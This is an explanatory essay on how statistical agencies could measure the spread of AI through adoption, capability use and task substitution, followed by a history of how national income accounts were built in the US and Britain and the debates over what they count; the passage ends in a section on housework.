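# Official statistics on the spread of AI, and what the invention of national accounts teaches about building them

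## What are official statistics, and what would they measure about AI?

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under published rules on method, confidentiality and release. Familiar examples are the unemployment rate, the inflation rate and the population count. A statistical agency is a government body that collects and publishes these figures. Many countries have one central statistical office. The United States divides the work among 13 agencies and three further units, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025). Governments now want official statistics on who uses artificial intelligence, what they use it for, and whether it is taking over work that people used to do.

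Unlike other government offices that hold data, a statistical agency may use its data only to describe groups. The National Academies illustrate the rule with household income. A statistical agency can use a family's answer to calculate the median income or the share of families below the poverty line. A welfare office can use the same number to decide whether that family gets food aid, but American law generally forbids a statistical agency to use it for any such decision. The same rule appears in the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which European statisticians first adopted in 1991 and the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014.

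### How an agency finds things out

Agencies rely mainly on three methods, and Statistics Canada's *Type of data* explains two of them with a school class. Measure every pupil's height and you have taken a census, or full count. Measure ten pupils out of thirty, preferably picked at random, and you have run a sample survey. (The remaining method, to stretch the example, would be to look up the heights in the school nurse's files.)

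A census has no sampling error and can show very small groups, but it is expensive, slow and a burden on everybody, so agencies ask few questions. A sample survey is quicker and cheaper, but its results vary slightly depending on who is sampled, and it may have too few respondents to describe a small town or a rare occupation. It also needs a sampling frame, which is the list of businesses or households from which the agency draws its sample, and enough people willing to reply. The National Academies report that response rates have fallen over the past decade.

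The nurse's files are administrative records, meaning information that an organisation keeps in order to run something, such as tax returns, payrolls, birth registrations or claims for unemployment benefit. Using them adds no burden for the public, and the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* (2025) advises an agency with a new request to check them first. But whoever set up the records chose the contents for their own purposes. American employers, for example, report each worker's wages to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau links these reports so that researchers can follow a worker from one employer to the next. The linked records give each worker's industry but not their occupation (Beech, 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*),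 so researchers cannot use them to find out what is happening to bookkeepers.

The main American source on AI is a sample survey, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau takes a sample of 1.2 million businesses, writes to a sixth of them every two weeks, and asks, among other things, whether they use AI (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). The nearest thing to an administrative record is the usage log, an AI company's record of what people ask its service to do. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) points out a weakness that usage logs share with administrative records, which is that the company sees the request but typically not the occupation of the person who typed it.

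Agencies also combine their sources into larger structures, the largest of which is the national accounts. These linked tables record a country's production, income and spending so that the totals agree. For example, household spending in shops must also appear as the shops' sales. Governments began compiling national accounts in the 1930s, and the economist Simon Kuznets's 1934 report to the US Senate was an early landmark.

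Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the best-known number in the accounts. BEA defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced in the country. The word "final" prevents double counting. *Gross Domestic Product*, a short description of the American figure, gives the example of a mill that sells cloth for $40 to a tailor, who sells the finished coat for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $140.

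### Adoption, capability use and task substitution

AI diffusion has at least three measurable parts. AI adoption is whether a business or person uses AI at all in a stated period. Capability use is how much of current AI's capability people use, for which work, and how intensively. Task substitution is AI doing a task that a person used to do, whether or not a job disappears.

An imaginary accounting firm with twenty staff shows how much these measures can differ. In January one of the partners buys a subscription to an AI service and uses it to tidy the wording of a letter. On the next survey form, the firm's answer changes from no to yes, and it counts as much in the adoption rate as a firm that runs its whole practice on AI. Yet its capability use is close to nil, and its staff still do all the tasks they did before.

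Over the following year the staff find more uses for the software. It reads clients' leases in full, which nobody at the firm ever had time to do. It also proposes a category for every transaction in the clients' books, but the bookkeeper does not trust it yet, so she still categorises them all herself and compares the results. Capability use has risen a lot. Adoption has not changed, because the firm was already counted as using AI. Task substitution has not changed either, because people still do everything they did before.

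Then the partner tells the bookkeeper to stop. The software handles the same transactions in the same way as the week before, so adoption and capability use don't change, but a task has passed from a person to a machine. The bookkeeper spends the spare hours chasing clients for missing receipts, and the firm's payroll shows the same twenty people on the same pay. Neither the yes-or-no survey nor the wage records would show that AI had replaced some human work that week.

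Real workplaces show similar gaps, at least between adoption and capability use. In a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers described by Equitable Growth, at least one worker in five used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but AI use exceeded 50% on fewer than 3% of individual tasks. Two users of the same tool may also benefit from it unequally. In a study of accountants summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior staff stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less. An adoption survey would count both groups as users but would not measure this difference.

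Existing statistics cover adoption best, partly because of habit. According to another National Academies study, statisticians have traditionally tracked profits, employment, investment, productivity and pay, and have done little to measure the tasks that make up the work. Even the adoption figures are coarse. They group accountants with lawyers, engineers, consultants and advertising agencies under "professional services", and Allen notes that no one can yet separate them in the data.

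### Who needs the figures

Central banks perhaps have the most immediate use for official statistics on AI. When unemployment rises, a central bank would normally consider cutting interest rates, on the reasoning that too little spending has put people out of work. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a case where this reasoning fails. She supposed that AI raises productivity and displaces workers at the same time, so unemployment rises while the economy grows strongly. Lower interest rates may do little for the displaced workers without also adding to inflation, and Cook thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better. To know which kind of unemployment it faces, a central bank has to know whether AI is causing it.

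The bank can also err the other way. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* explains that if AI allows the economy to produce more and the bank mistakes the extra output for excess spending, it will raise rates when it ought to lower them. The bank already relies on rough estimates of the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. The commentary compares early estimates for 111 quarters with today's estimates for the same quarters. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the early estimate had the wrong sign. Better figures on AI would not have prevented those errors, most of which date from before AI mattered to the economy, but they might prevent AI from adding to them.

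The same commentary cites work by Karger and colleagues on why economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 differ. Disagreement about what a given level of AI capability would do to the economy accounted for about 16% of the spread, some fifty times as much as disagreement about how capable AI will become. If that is right, a record of what happens inside firms that use AI will help a central bank much more than another test of what the models can do. Nobody can yet connect a firm's adoption of AI to its prices, headcount and output.

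Decisions about training need more detail than this. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), a research organisation, says that displaced workers looking for a new career and students choosing what to learn are among those who depend on good labour statistics. A public training programme has to choose its courses a year or two ahead of the jobs, so it needs to know which tasks employers are handing over to software. By the time employment figures show an occupation shrinking, the workers who needed the warning have already lost their jobs. Beech notes that trade shocks and earlier waves of technology displaced millions of American workers over five decades, and that the data and policies for responding were inadequate.

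The timeliest source for unemployment support is the weekly count of insurance claims, but it misses many people. Independent contractors are generally not eligible, and Beech cites Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that under half of jobless people filed a claim in some years. A freelance bookkeeper who loses every client to software would not appear in the claims. If AI hurts freelancers most, a government that watches only the claims will conclude that AI is having little effect.

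Lawmakers who want to regulate AI at work need to know how many firms and workers a rule would reach. Beech cites a 2024 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 90% of the responding American firms had at least one software tool that instructs or monitors workers in place of a manager. In the same year, the Census Bureau's adoption rate for AI was below 10%. Not all of this software is AI, and the two surveys drew on different sets of firms, so both figures may be correct. But a legislator who had only one of these figures would write a different law depending on which one it was.

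### When vendors and consultancies do the counting

Private companies already publish many figures on AI, but these can mislead a government that relies on them alone. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports a comparison by Baily and colleagues of two figures for the share of firms using AI, about 9% from the Census Bureau and 72% from the consultancy McKinsey. Baily and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the firms, because the Census Bureau had a representative sample, in which few firms were large. The gap could arise without dishonesty, but a minister who had only the 72% would think that nearly three quarters of the country's businesses had taken up AI, when most businesses are small and most small ones had not.

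A company that sells AI, or advice about AI, also benefits when its customers believe that their competitors are ahead of them, and Beech warns that private surveys may reflect the interests of whoever conducts them. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, adds two problems that would remain even if every company were honest. The customers of one payroll or payments firm do not represent all businesses, and the firm may stop publishing its figures when doing so is no longer profitable. A data source can also end because its funding runs out. Money and Banking recommends that the Federal Reserve take note of a monthly expert survey on AI, but the survey is privately funded and due to end in 2028.

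Private data is still useful. Goldschlag grants that payroll and job-posting files are often large enough to show small groups that a survey cannot, and that usage logs contain information that surveys would struggle to collect. The National Academies treat private data as an increasingly important input for statistical agencies, provided that the agencies examine its integrity carefully. The danger is in relying on private data alone, because then there is no independent figure to check it against.

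### Three hurdles

Ron Jarmin of the US Census Bureau thinks measuring AI's economic impact is clearly a job for statistical agencies. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin (2026) recalls that the agencies were not ready for computers and online commerce in the 1990s, but he thinks they are much better equipped today. They still have to agree on what to count, ask about it reliably, and get people to believe the results.

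Agreeing on what to count is hard. If the accounting firm's tax software has included machine learning for years, was the firm using AI before the partner bought the subscription? And should surveys count firms or workers? Allen compares three good American surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers had an employer that had adopted AI in some form. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warns that without consistent definitions it is difficult to compare firms, industries and regions.

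A reliable survey asks questions that the person filling in the form can answer. A partner answering for a firm may not know what the junior staff do with a chatbot, and in the last BTOS rounds of 2025 about one respondent in ten answered "do not know". Others will guess, or will take "artificial intelligence" to mean robots. Early surveys of workers found far more AI use than surveys of firms did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* concluded that most of the gap came from measurement, rather than from employees hiding their AI use from their employers.

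A statistical agency needs the trust of both the people who answer its surveys and the people who use its results. A partner who plans to do without two bookkeepers next year is unlikely to tell an agency that might pass the information to a regulator or a newspaper, so the agency needs a credible promise of confidentiality to get honest answers. Its results also have to be accepted by groups that disagree about AI, such as a trade union and a software company, so that they can argue from the same figures. Under the UN principles, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish them, which at least lets a reader who dislikes a result see how the agency reached it.

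## How did governments come to have national accounts?

In 1931 the US government had thousands of economic statistics but no figure for the economy as a whole. That July the Commerce Department's monthly magazine, the *Survey of Current Business*, offered readers "2000 business movements" from 49 federal agencies and 160 industry associations and firms, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Origins of the Survey of Current Business* (2020). An official could follow steel output or freight-car loadings from month to month. But tons of steel and carloads of wheat have no common unit, so nobody could add them up to learn how much income the country had lost, or who had lost it.

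Private researchers had already estimated national income. The most thorough series, by Willford King at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation in New York, stopped at 1929. The Federal Trade Commission had published its own estimates in 1926 but never continued them. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012) recounts that when the Senate took up the subject in 1931, the best available series did not cover the Depression.

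President Hoover expected a short, sharp downturn like that of 1920–21, and at first opposed major federal intervention. By King's figures, income fell 14.4% in that earlier slump. No comparable figure existed for the new one, so Hoover's guess was hard to refute. Bank failures and unemployment changed his policy anyway, so it is unclear whether a better figure would have done so.

Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin thought federal spending could end the Depression, and wanted to know where the money should go. He also had in mind the First World War, when a lack of data had made economic planning difficult (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting*, 2020). In June 1932 the Senate passed his resolution telling the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929, 1930 and 1931. Nobody at the department knew how to do this, so it borrowed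 Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau, where he had taken over the work on national income (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy*, 2013). In January 1933 Kuznets set up a working group that included his former student Robert Nathan.

### The 1934 report

The result was the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which reached the Senate on 4 January 1934 and covered one more year than the senators had requested. Its acknowledgements name eleven people, including Kuznets and several clerical and statistical assistants.

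Kuznets reported two versions of national income. Income produced is the market value of the year's goods and services, minus the materials and equipment used up in making them. Income paid out is what individuals received, such as wages, salaries, interest and dividends. He illustrated the difference with a manufacturer whose net product is $1,000,000 and who pays out $900,000. The remaining $100,000 is business savings, which is part of income produced but not of income paid out. In a bad year the manufacturer may pay out more than its net product, making business savings negative.

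The team could reach a total by studying what industries produced, adding up what people received, or adding up what people spent and saved. Kuznets mostly started with production and the payments it generated, because those data were the most plentiful. For each industry, the team added up wages, salaries, interest, dividends and other payments to individuals, leaving out payments from one business to another. It then added business savings to get income produced.

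Almost all of the data had been collected for other purposes. The team used the censuses of manufacturing, mining, farming and trade, the railways' reports to their regulator, and payroll data from a few states. The tax office made special tabulations of company returns, and Ohio's labour statisticians supplied many unpublished figures. Where there were no records, the team sent questionnaires to doctors, dentists, engineers, accountants and others.

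These sources did not fit together well. The tax office, for example, sorted companies into industries differently from the census, so an industry's dividend and wage figures might come from different sets of firms. Data were scanty for construction, road haulage, trade, most of finance, services and even parts of government. Kuznets admitted that some of the industry estimates were "at best only well-considered guesses", but he preferred publishing them to hiding them inside a larger total.

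The estimate of business savings depended heavily on one assumption about farming. Nobody knew how much money farmers took out of their farms to live on, so the team assumed that they took the equivalent of a wage for themselves and their families, and counted the rest as business savings. For 1929 this came to $1.2 billion, around 60% of the country's business savings.

The main results were these:

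| | 1929, $ billion | 1932, $ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81.1 | 48.9 | −40% |
| of which wages in mining, manufacturing, construction, railways and shipping | 17.2 | 6.8 | −60% |
| of which interest | 5.7 | 5.5 | −3% |
| Business savings | 1.9 | −9.5 | |
| Income produced | 83.0 | 39.4 | −53% |

A senator could now see, as he could not have from the 2,000 business movements, that the slump was nearly three times as deep as that of 1920–21 by King's measure. People who lived on interest had kept almost all their income, while wage earners in heavy industry had lost well over half of theirs.

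Part of the fall in income reflected lower prices. To remove their effect, Kuznets needed a price index, a measure of how much prices had changed, but he did not have a good one. The official cost-of-living index covered only urban wage earners and relied on a survey of their spending from 15 years earlier. Using that index, he estimated that the purchasing power of income paid out had fallen by perhaps 25%. For income produced, he used wholesale prices and estimated a fall of 30 to 40%. He described both figures as approximate.

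### Kuznets's warnings

Few official statistics have come with as many warnings as these. Kuznets called the total "an amalgam of accurate and approximate estimates" and thought it practically impossible to work out the error in each part. Readers should therefore not take a small change in national income as proof that anything had changed. He urged anyone who used the figures to study the sources and methods first. He also published the parts in as much detail as he could, so that a reader who disagreed with his definition could take the total apart and build another. (The dispute over what belongs in the total was already under way, and Kuznets later became one of its fiercest participants.)

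Kuznets worried about misuse even more than error, because national income bears on conflicts between social groups, in which an oversimplified argument often works best. One abuse was to conclude from a 30% fall in income that the nation's welfare had fallen by 30%. Another was to call government salaries or interest payments a "burden" on national income. Kuznets pointed out that a civil servant's salary is part of national income, just as a doctor's fees are. Calling it a burden assumes that the civil servant does nothing useful in return, which a statistician cannot determine from the income figures.

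In *National Income, 1929-1932*, a National Bureau bulletin of 7 June, Kuznets (1934) revised estimates that the Bureau had published on 26 January. He had told readers of the Senate report to expect revisions to the 1932 figures, because that year's company data were still preliminary.

The report was still popular. Businesses used it for market analysis, newspapers covered it widely, and it outsold the government's *Statistical Abstract*, as Fogel and colleagues note. In December 1934 the department asked Nathan to come back and run a permanent national income section, which published new estimates every year. This was perhaps as important as the report itself, because the Federal Trade Commission had also produced official estimates, but no one had the job of making the next ones.

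### A place to argue about methods

Annual figures made the disagreements over method more pressing, because the compilers had to settle them somehow for each edition. In 1936 the National Bureau brought together economists from universities and government departments in the Conference on Research in Income and Wealth. In the conference's first volume of papers, published the next year, Morris Copeland questioned whether the services of "shyster lawyers" should count towards national income, and Kuznets replied at length.

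In the late 1930s the Commerce Department renamed both of its measures, for reasons Kane traces to Kuznets's contribution to that 1937 volume. "Income produced" became "national income", and "income paid out" became "income payments to individuals". The Conference had no authority over the department, but the people who compiled the figures and the people most likely to attack them were reading the same papers. Both the department and the National Bureau wanted a measure that most economists could accept. They got one for ordinary goods and services sold in the market, but continued to disagree about government and the household.

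*The History of the United States National Income and Product Accounts* (Carson 1975) is the standard history of this period. It draws extensively on interviews with participants to trace how a single total in 1932 became a set of accounts by 1947. Carol Carson was an insider who worked at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the successor of Nathan's section, and served on the Conference's executive committee. Interviews capture much that was never written down, though people tend to remember their own side of an argument best.

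### Britain publishes its figures

Britain had statisticians who could estimate national income, but no official series. *Constructing National Income in Britain, 1907-41* (Tribe, 2005) traces the statistical work from the first Census of Production in 1907. *John Maynard Keynes and the Development of National Accounts in Britain, 1895–1941* (Tily, 2009) names the pioneers as Alfred Flux, Arthur Bowley and Josiah Stamp, and later Colin Clark. The Treasury wanted their totals only occasionally. *The moments of, and movements for national accounts* (Fright, 2020) cites an example from the Treasury's files. In 1916, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) wanted to send the Americans a figure during talks on Britain's foreign debt, but he had no recent official estimate and had to ask "expert statisticians" for one.

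The Treasury ran the budget on a cash basis, and its rule for war finance allowed it to borrow as long as taxes covered the interest on the debt. Officials could apply that rule without knowing the size of the economy.

The Second World War made the rule inadequate, because the government was about to buy so much that it might drive up prices for everybody. In October 1939 John Maynard Keynes, who then held no government post, lectured on the problem in Cambridge. He followed the lecture with articles in *The Times* in November and a pamphlet, *How to Pay for the War*, in 1940. Keynes argued that the government could spend only so much before inflation set in, and that one could calculate this limit.

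Keynes later set out the reasoning in a Treasury paper. In his example, the government borrows an extra £500 million and spends it. It hires people who had no work, at a cost of £200 million, so the public has £200 million more to spend. It also moves £150 million worth of workers from civilian production to munitions, and takes another £150 million of goods that civilians would have bought, so the shops have £300 million less to sell. At the old prices, this leaves a gap of £500 million between what people have to spend and what they can buy. Taxes or extra saving can close the gap; otherwise prices will rise until it closes. Keynes wanted part of the saving to be compulsory, with the government holding back some of people's pay and returning it after the war.

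To use this method on a real budget, the Treasury needed figures for everyone's income, spending, saving and taxes, based on the same definitions. Keynes complained in the pamphlet about the state of the statistics, according to Tily's review of a later history of GDP. The economist Austin Robinson, who had heard Keynes speak in Cambridge, pressed the government to hire two people to measure national income. The posts went to James Meade, who was already designing the tables, and Richard Stone, who joined him in 1940 to fill them in.

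Their estimates might have stayed inside the government if a magazine had not published its own figure. Early in 1941 *The Economist* put national income at £8,120 million, using Clark's definition, which counted depreciation twice. Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, then quoted £8,000 million in the House of Commons as if it were authoritative. Keynes, then advising the Treasury, reported this to senior officials on 7 February. A few days later he told them that Lord Catto, a fellow adviser, had complained that critics on all sides were using the article to attack him. Parliament was relying on a magazine's figure because the Treasury had published nothing, much as a legislator today can quote a consultancy's figure for AI adoption.

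On 7 April 1941 the Chancellor, Kingsley Wood, presented the budget together with a White Paper, an official document for Parliament. One half explained how the government was financing the war, and the other gave Meade and Stone's estimates of national income and expenditure for 1938 and 1940. The two halves depended on each other. In the 1942 edition, total personal income was the same in the taxation table as in the national accounts, so an error in one was likely to show up in the other. Keynes wrote to his mother that the budget and White Paper were "really a revolution in public finance". *The Economist* conceded the point about depreciation.

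Historians disagree about what led the government to publish the figures. Benjamin Mitra-Kahn stresses Keynes's lobbying inside the Treasury, while Fright argues that pressure from Parliament forced the government to publish. The timing supports Fright, but much of the evidence for that pressure comes from letters by Keynes, who wanted the figures published. Most likely, the row in Parliament gave Keynes the argument he needed to get them published.

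### How the United States used its figures in the war

In the United States, Nathan moved in June 1940 to a commission that advised President Roosevelt on rearmament. The army and navy planners would not help him estimate what they might need, so he looked at what the country could make instead. About one worker in seven was still unemployed, and Nathan's team estimated that at full employment the armed forces could take 45% of gross national product (GNP), leaving the rest for essential civilian needs.

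GNP covers the output of a country's residents and their property, including property abroad, whereas GDP covers production within the country's borders. Both are called gross because they don't deduct the wear on machinery and buildings. The Commerce Department introduced its own annual GNP estimates early in 1942 under Milton Gilbert, who had taken over the work. He explained in the March *Survey of Current Business* why the older measure was misleading people.

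Roosevelt had proposed to spend $56 billion on defence in 1943. Analysts subtracted this from an expected national income of $110 billion and found $54 billion left for everything else, against $81 billion in 1941. It seemed that civilians would have to give up a third of what they had. Gilbert objected that the two numbers did not cover the same things. When the government buys a tank, the price includes the manufacturer's taxes and the wear on its machines, but national income leaves both out. Defence spending should have been compared with GNP, which includes them. The government could also spend the taxes on the war, and firms could put off replacing old machines.

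His breakdown was less alarming. About 42% of the war output needed in 1943 would come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity. Another 48% would be diverted from private investment and durable goods such as cars, and only about 10% from everyday goods, consumer services and the government's other work. Kane concludes that the switch to GNP made more ambitious war production look attainable.

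The armed forces' targets, however, were too high. In January 1942 Roosevelt announced that the country would build 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks the next. Nathan now chaired the planning committee of the War Production Board, with Kuznets as its chief economist. They feared that factories would turn out tanks without treads and planes without propellers, because manufacturers could not increase production of every component at the same rate. In a highly classified memorandum, Kuznets used national income methods to show that the country would end up with more usable weapons if it set lower targets. Senior officers disagreed, but the administration sided with the economists, and the services eventually accepted the cuts.

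Fogel and colleagues consider this use of national income accounting the economists' most important contribution to victory. They may be right, but Robert Fogel was a student of Kuznets, and their history relies partly on Nathan's own recollections half a century later. The accounts were only part of the method. Nathan's group had also been estimating shortages of particular materials since 1940, because a total in dollars does not show that copper will run out before steel.

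The war also changed the form of the figures. In 1942 Gilbert's staff still lacked full data on spending, so they calculated GNP by adding business taxes and depreciation to national income. They estimated part of consumer spending as whatever was left over, so they could not use it to check the other figures. By July 1947 they had enough data to publish a complete set of accounts, in 48 tables (*National Income and Product Accounts of the United States, 1929–97*). Income and spending now came from largely separate sources, so the statisticians could detect mistakes by comparing the two.

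The Senate requested the 1934 report to understand the Depression, and in it Kuznets measured national income rather than GDP, so the claim sometimes made that GDP was invented for war in 1934 is wrong. La Follette's memory of the First World War is about as close as the report comes to a military purpose. Mathews (2025), in *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*, makes the more careful claim that GDP's history is "mostly a war story" going back to William Petty's estimates during the Anglo-Dutch war of the 1660s. That description fits Petty, the British White Paper and American GNP, but not the 1934 report. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Timeline 75th Anniversary* (2021) makes the same division, describing national income as a response to the Depression and GNP as a product of planning for the Second World War.

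### From two countries to a world standard

The Bretton Woods agreements of July 1944 created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and set rules for exchange rates. They did not set a standard for national accounts, although a common story says the Allies adopted GDP there. There was hardly a standard to adopt, since Britain and the United States still defined their totals differently. Statisticians from those two countries and Canada met in Washington that September to bring their tables closer together. The main American figure remained GNP until 1991, when the government switched to GDP.

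A League of Nations committee led by Stone produced the first international guidance. The United Nations published the committee's report in 1947, with a long appendix by Stone. He proposed linked accounts for businesses, households, government and the rest of the world, with national income as just one of the totals a reader could take from them.

The Marshall Plan gave European governments a practical reason to follow this advice. The US Congress allocated $12.4 billion over four years from 1948, and the Americans encouraged the Europeans to draw up their own plan for using it. The recipients' joint body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, had to compare needs and progress across countries whose statistics were often incompatible. It set up a research unit in Cambridge under Stone, which trained national statisticians and drafted a common system. From 1950 Gilbert ran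 the organisation's national accounts, so the leading British and American compilers now worked for the same body.

The method was also spreading outside Europe and North America. Accounts for Nigeria, then a British colony, appeared in 1951. Stone's colleagues in Cambridge had compiled them. According to Fright, the Colonial Office wanted its territories to plan their finances the way Britain did.

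In 1953 the United Nations published *A System of National Accounts and Supporting Tables*, written by a group that Stone chaired. The short document had six standard accounts and twelve tables, and it set out definitions that both rich and poor countries could use. No government had to adopt it, and the United States kept the layout of its own 1947 accounts.

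## How did national accountants decide what to count?

National accountants chose their definitions to answer particular questions, and they disagreed about which questions mattered. A loaf of bread from a shop was easy to count once they had a way to avoid counting the flour twice. They had more difficulty with things that nobody sells in a shop, such as an army, a parent's cooking or the use of one's own house.

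Take the loaf first. A farmer who buys nothing from anyone sells grain to a miller for 100. The miller sells flour to a baker for 160, and the baker sells bread to households for 250. Sales add up to 510, although households have only 250 worth of bread. Accountants therefore add up value added instead, which is a business's sales minus whatever it buys from other businesses and uses up. With some invented wages and profits, the example looks like this:

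| | Sales | Purchases | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Miller | 160 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Baker | 250 | 160 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Total | 510 | 260 | 250 | 170 | 80 |

Value added, wages plus profits, and household spending on bread all come to 250. They have to agree, because whatever households pay for the bread ends up as somebody's income.

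In practice, accountants take the totals from different records, so they can use one to check another. If tax returns show wages and profits of only 235, perhaps the baker has hidden 15 from the tax office. Milton Gilbert of the Commerce Department told an international meeting in Washington that the two sides of the accounts ought to balance "but they seldom do", which forced his staff to go back through every component to find the error (Gilbert, Clark and colleagues, *The Measurement of National Wealth*, 1949). He complained of payroll figures that did not equal the number of workers times their pay.

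But balanced accounts can leave things out. If the accountants valued the sandwiches families make from the bread, they could add the same sum to output, income and spending, and the totals would still agree. Simon Kuznets made this point against Gilbert's team in 1948, writing that "nothing in the system of accounts compels one" to define the totals as the team had.

### Are tanks a final product?

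Kuznets had been asking for a different total for over a decade. In *Concepts of National Income* (1937), he accepted that the usual estimates treat anything that fetches a price on a legal market as productive, but he wanted somebody to try another standard as well. His alternative total would leave out armaments, most advertising, and a good deal of finance and speculation. It would also leave out subways and expensive city housing, which he thought people paid for mainly to earn a living. He admitted that this would only replace one idea of productivity with another.

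Gilbert had a more practical complaint about national income. As editor of the *Survey of Current Business*, he had to explain the past year every January using its 2,000 or so statistical series. He hoped the national income estimates would tie the series together, but found that the estimates "did not explain what had happened to the economy at all". They gave him a measure of the economy, but he needed a description of who had spent how much on what.

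His team therefore classified purchases for gross national product (GNP) by who bought them. As Kane explains, anything a household buys is a final product, and so is anything the government buys, including tanks. The buildings and machines that a business buys are also final products. Anything else a business buys and uses up is an intermediate product, because its cost is already in the price of what the business sells.

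Gilbert's GNP also included business taxes, which made up $15.8 billion of the $114.7 billion total for 1941 in his article for the U.S. Department of Commerce. He explained in a footnote that Kuznets's GNP estimates differed from his own because the two measures "were designed for different purposes".

Kuznets thought that including both business taxes and all government spending counted some government services twice. Suppose the baker hires a night watchman for 10 and raises the price of the bread to 260. Final spending is then 260. The next year, the city starts sending a policeman and taxes the baker 10 to cover his cost, so the baker lets the watchman go. The bread still costs 260, but Gilbert's total rises to 270 because it also includes the 10 the government spends on the policeman. There is no more bread than before, and the bakery is no safer. Kuznets would treat the policeman as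 an input to the bread, like the watchman, and keep the total at 260.

War was a harder case, and Kuznets (1945) argued in *Treatment of War Output* that anyone who estimates national product has to decide what the economy is for. He rejected several ways of avoiding that decision. One was to count weapons as a kind of consumer good because the public wanted the war. But by that reasoning steel ingots are final products too, since steelmakers ultimately work for consumers. Another was to add up the labour and materials that went into the weapons. Kuznets replied that resources are valuable only because of what people make with them, so this method implicitly treats a tank as equal to the cars that the same factory might have built.

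He wrote that in peacetime, estimators assume that "production is for man, not man for production". If that also holds in war, a tank resembles a factory machine, because it helps to protect the supply of consumer goods in later years. Estimators should then count only the new tanks minus those the army has used up.

Kuznets's measure of growth in national product from 1939 to 1943 depended heavily on how fast he assumed an army used up its weapons. He tried two rough assumptions. In the first, he treated 1939 to 1968 as a single cycle from one major war to the next, and spread the cost of all its war goods evenly over the 30 years. National product then rose 148%, from $60.6 billion in 1939 to $150.1 billion in 1943. In the second, he assumed that 30% of war goods disappeared in the year of production and that the rest lasted ten years. National product then rose only 86%, from $71.7 billion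 to $133.3 billion. He meant the figures as illustrations, but they show how hard it would have been to publish such a total every year.

The dispute peaked in 1948, when the *Review of Economics and Statistics* asked Kuznets to review the department's new accounts. *Intermediate Goods and Duplication*, a blog essay that sides with Kuznets, quotes both his review and the reply. Kuznets wrote that treating the government itself as the ultimate consumer would be "fetishism, with dangerous implications". Gilbert and three colleagues answered that nobody could examine every purchase to see what it was for, and that "any measure of total production must be somewhat conventional". They granted that similar things could count as final or intermediate depending on a country's institutions, as the watchman and the policeman do.

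One of the three, George Jaszi, later gave a fuller reply in *The Conceptual Basis of the Accounts* (1958). He pointed out that households also buy burglar alarms, watchdogs and bodyguards, which are as much a regrettable necessity as an army. In his example of coal, a family that burns more because its furnace has become less efficient is no better off, but a family that burns more in an unchanged furnace has a warmer house. An accountant who left out coal to avoid counting the first family's extra coal as a gain would miss the second family's gain. Jaszi concluded that accountants can measure what people buy but not the satisfaction they get from it.

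This is a strong argument against publishing Kuznets's ideal total as the official one. It is a weaker defence of including everything the government buys, because Kuznets had never limited his objection to government. His 1937 list included advertising and subways, and Jaszi acknowledged in a footnote that Kuznets knew the problem was general.

Richard Stone tried to settle the dispute at the Washington meeting. He distinguished the government adviser, who needs facts about how the economy works, from the scholar who wants to compare welfare. He thought the adviser could manage with conventions, as a company's accountant does. Kuznets replied that he accepted such accounts as a description, but that the conventions contained hidden judgments about welfare. For example, the accountants left out illegal trades, presumably because these met no recognised want, but counted war spending in full.

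*The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why the department won. She says that welfare was "a peacetime luxury" and that the president wanted a measure in which more spending on arms did not appear to reduce output. This explains why the 1937 proposal failed. It fits the 1945 figures less well, because by then Kuznets counted between $46 billion and $63 billion of the $81 billion of war output in 1943.

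The department's total also suited what governments wanted to do after the war. The Employment Act of 1946 gave the federal government a role in steadying the economy, which it could do through taxes and spending. For that purpose, a dollar spent on tanks matters as much as a dollar spent on schools, because both become someone's income. An official using a total that left out tanks would underestimate demand and might cut taxes when inflation was already rising. The department also had a permanent staff to produce the figures, and Gilbert and Stone went on to shape the international rules.

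Kuznets got part of what he wanted. Jaszi thought the main practical lesson of the dispute was to classify government spending by function, and from 1958 the department published more of this detail, so readers who object to counting defence can subtract it, though most readers don't. Arthur Smithies, another speaker in Washington, expected politicians to use a single figure for national income whatever statisticians thought of it, and "probably" to misuse it. He therefore thought statisticians should supply the best figure they could, with a few simple rules for using it.

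### Housework, houses and banks

The production boundary is the rule for which activities count as production in the national accounts. Unpaid housework falls outside it. The economist Arthur Pigou noticed that if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, national income falls, though she does the same work as before.

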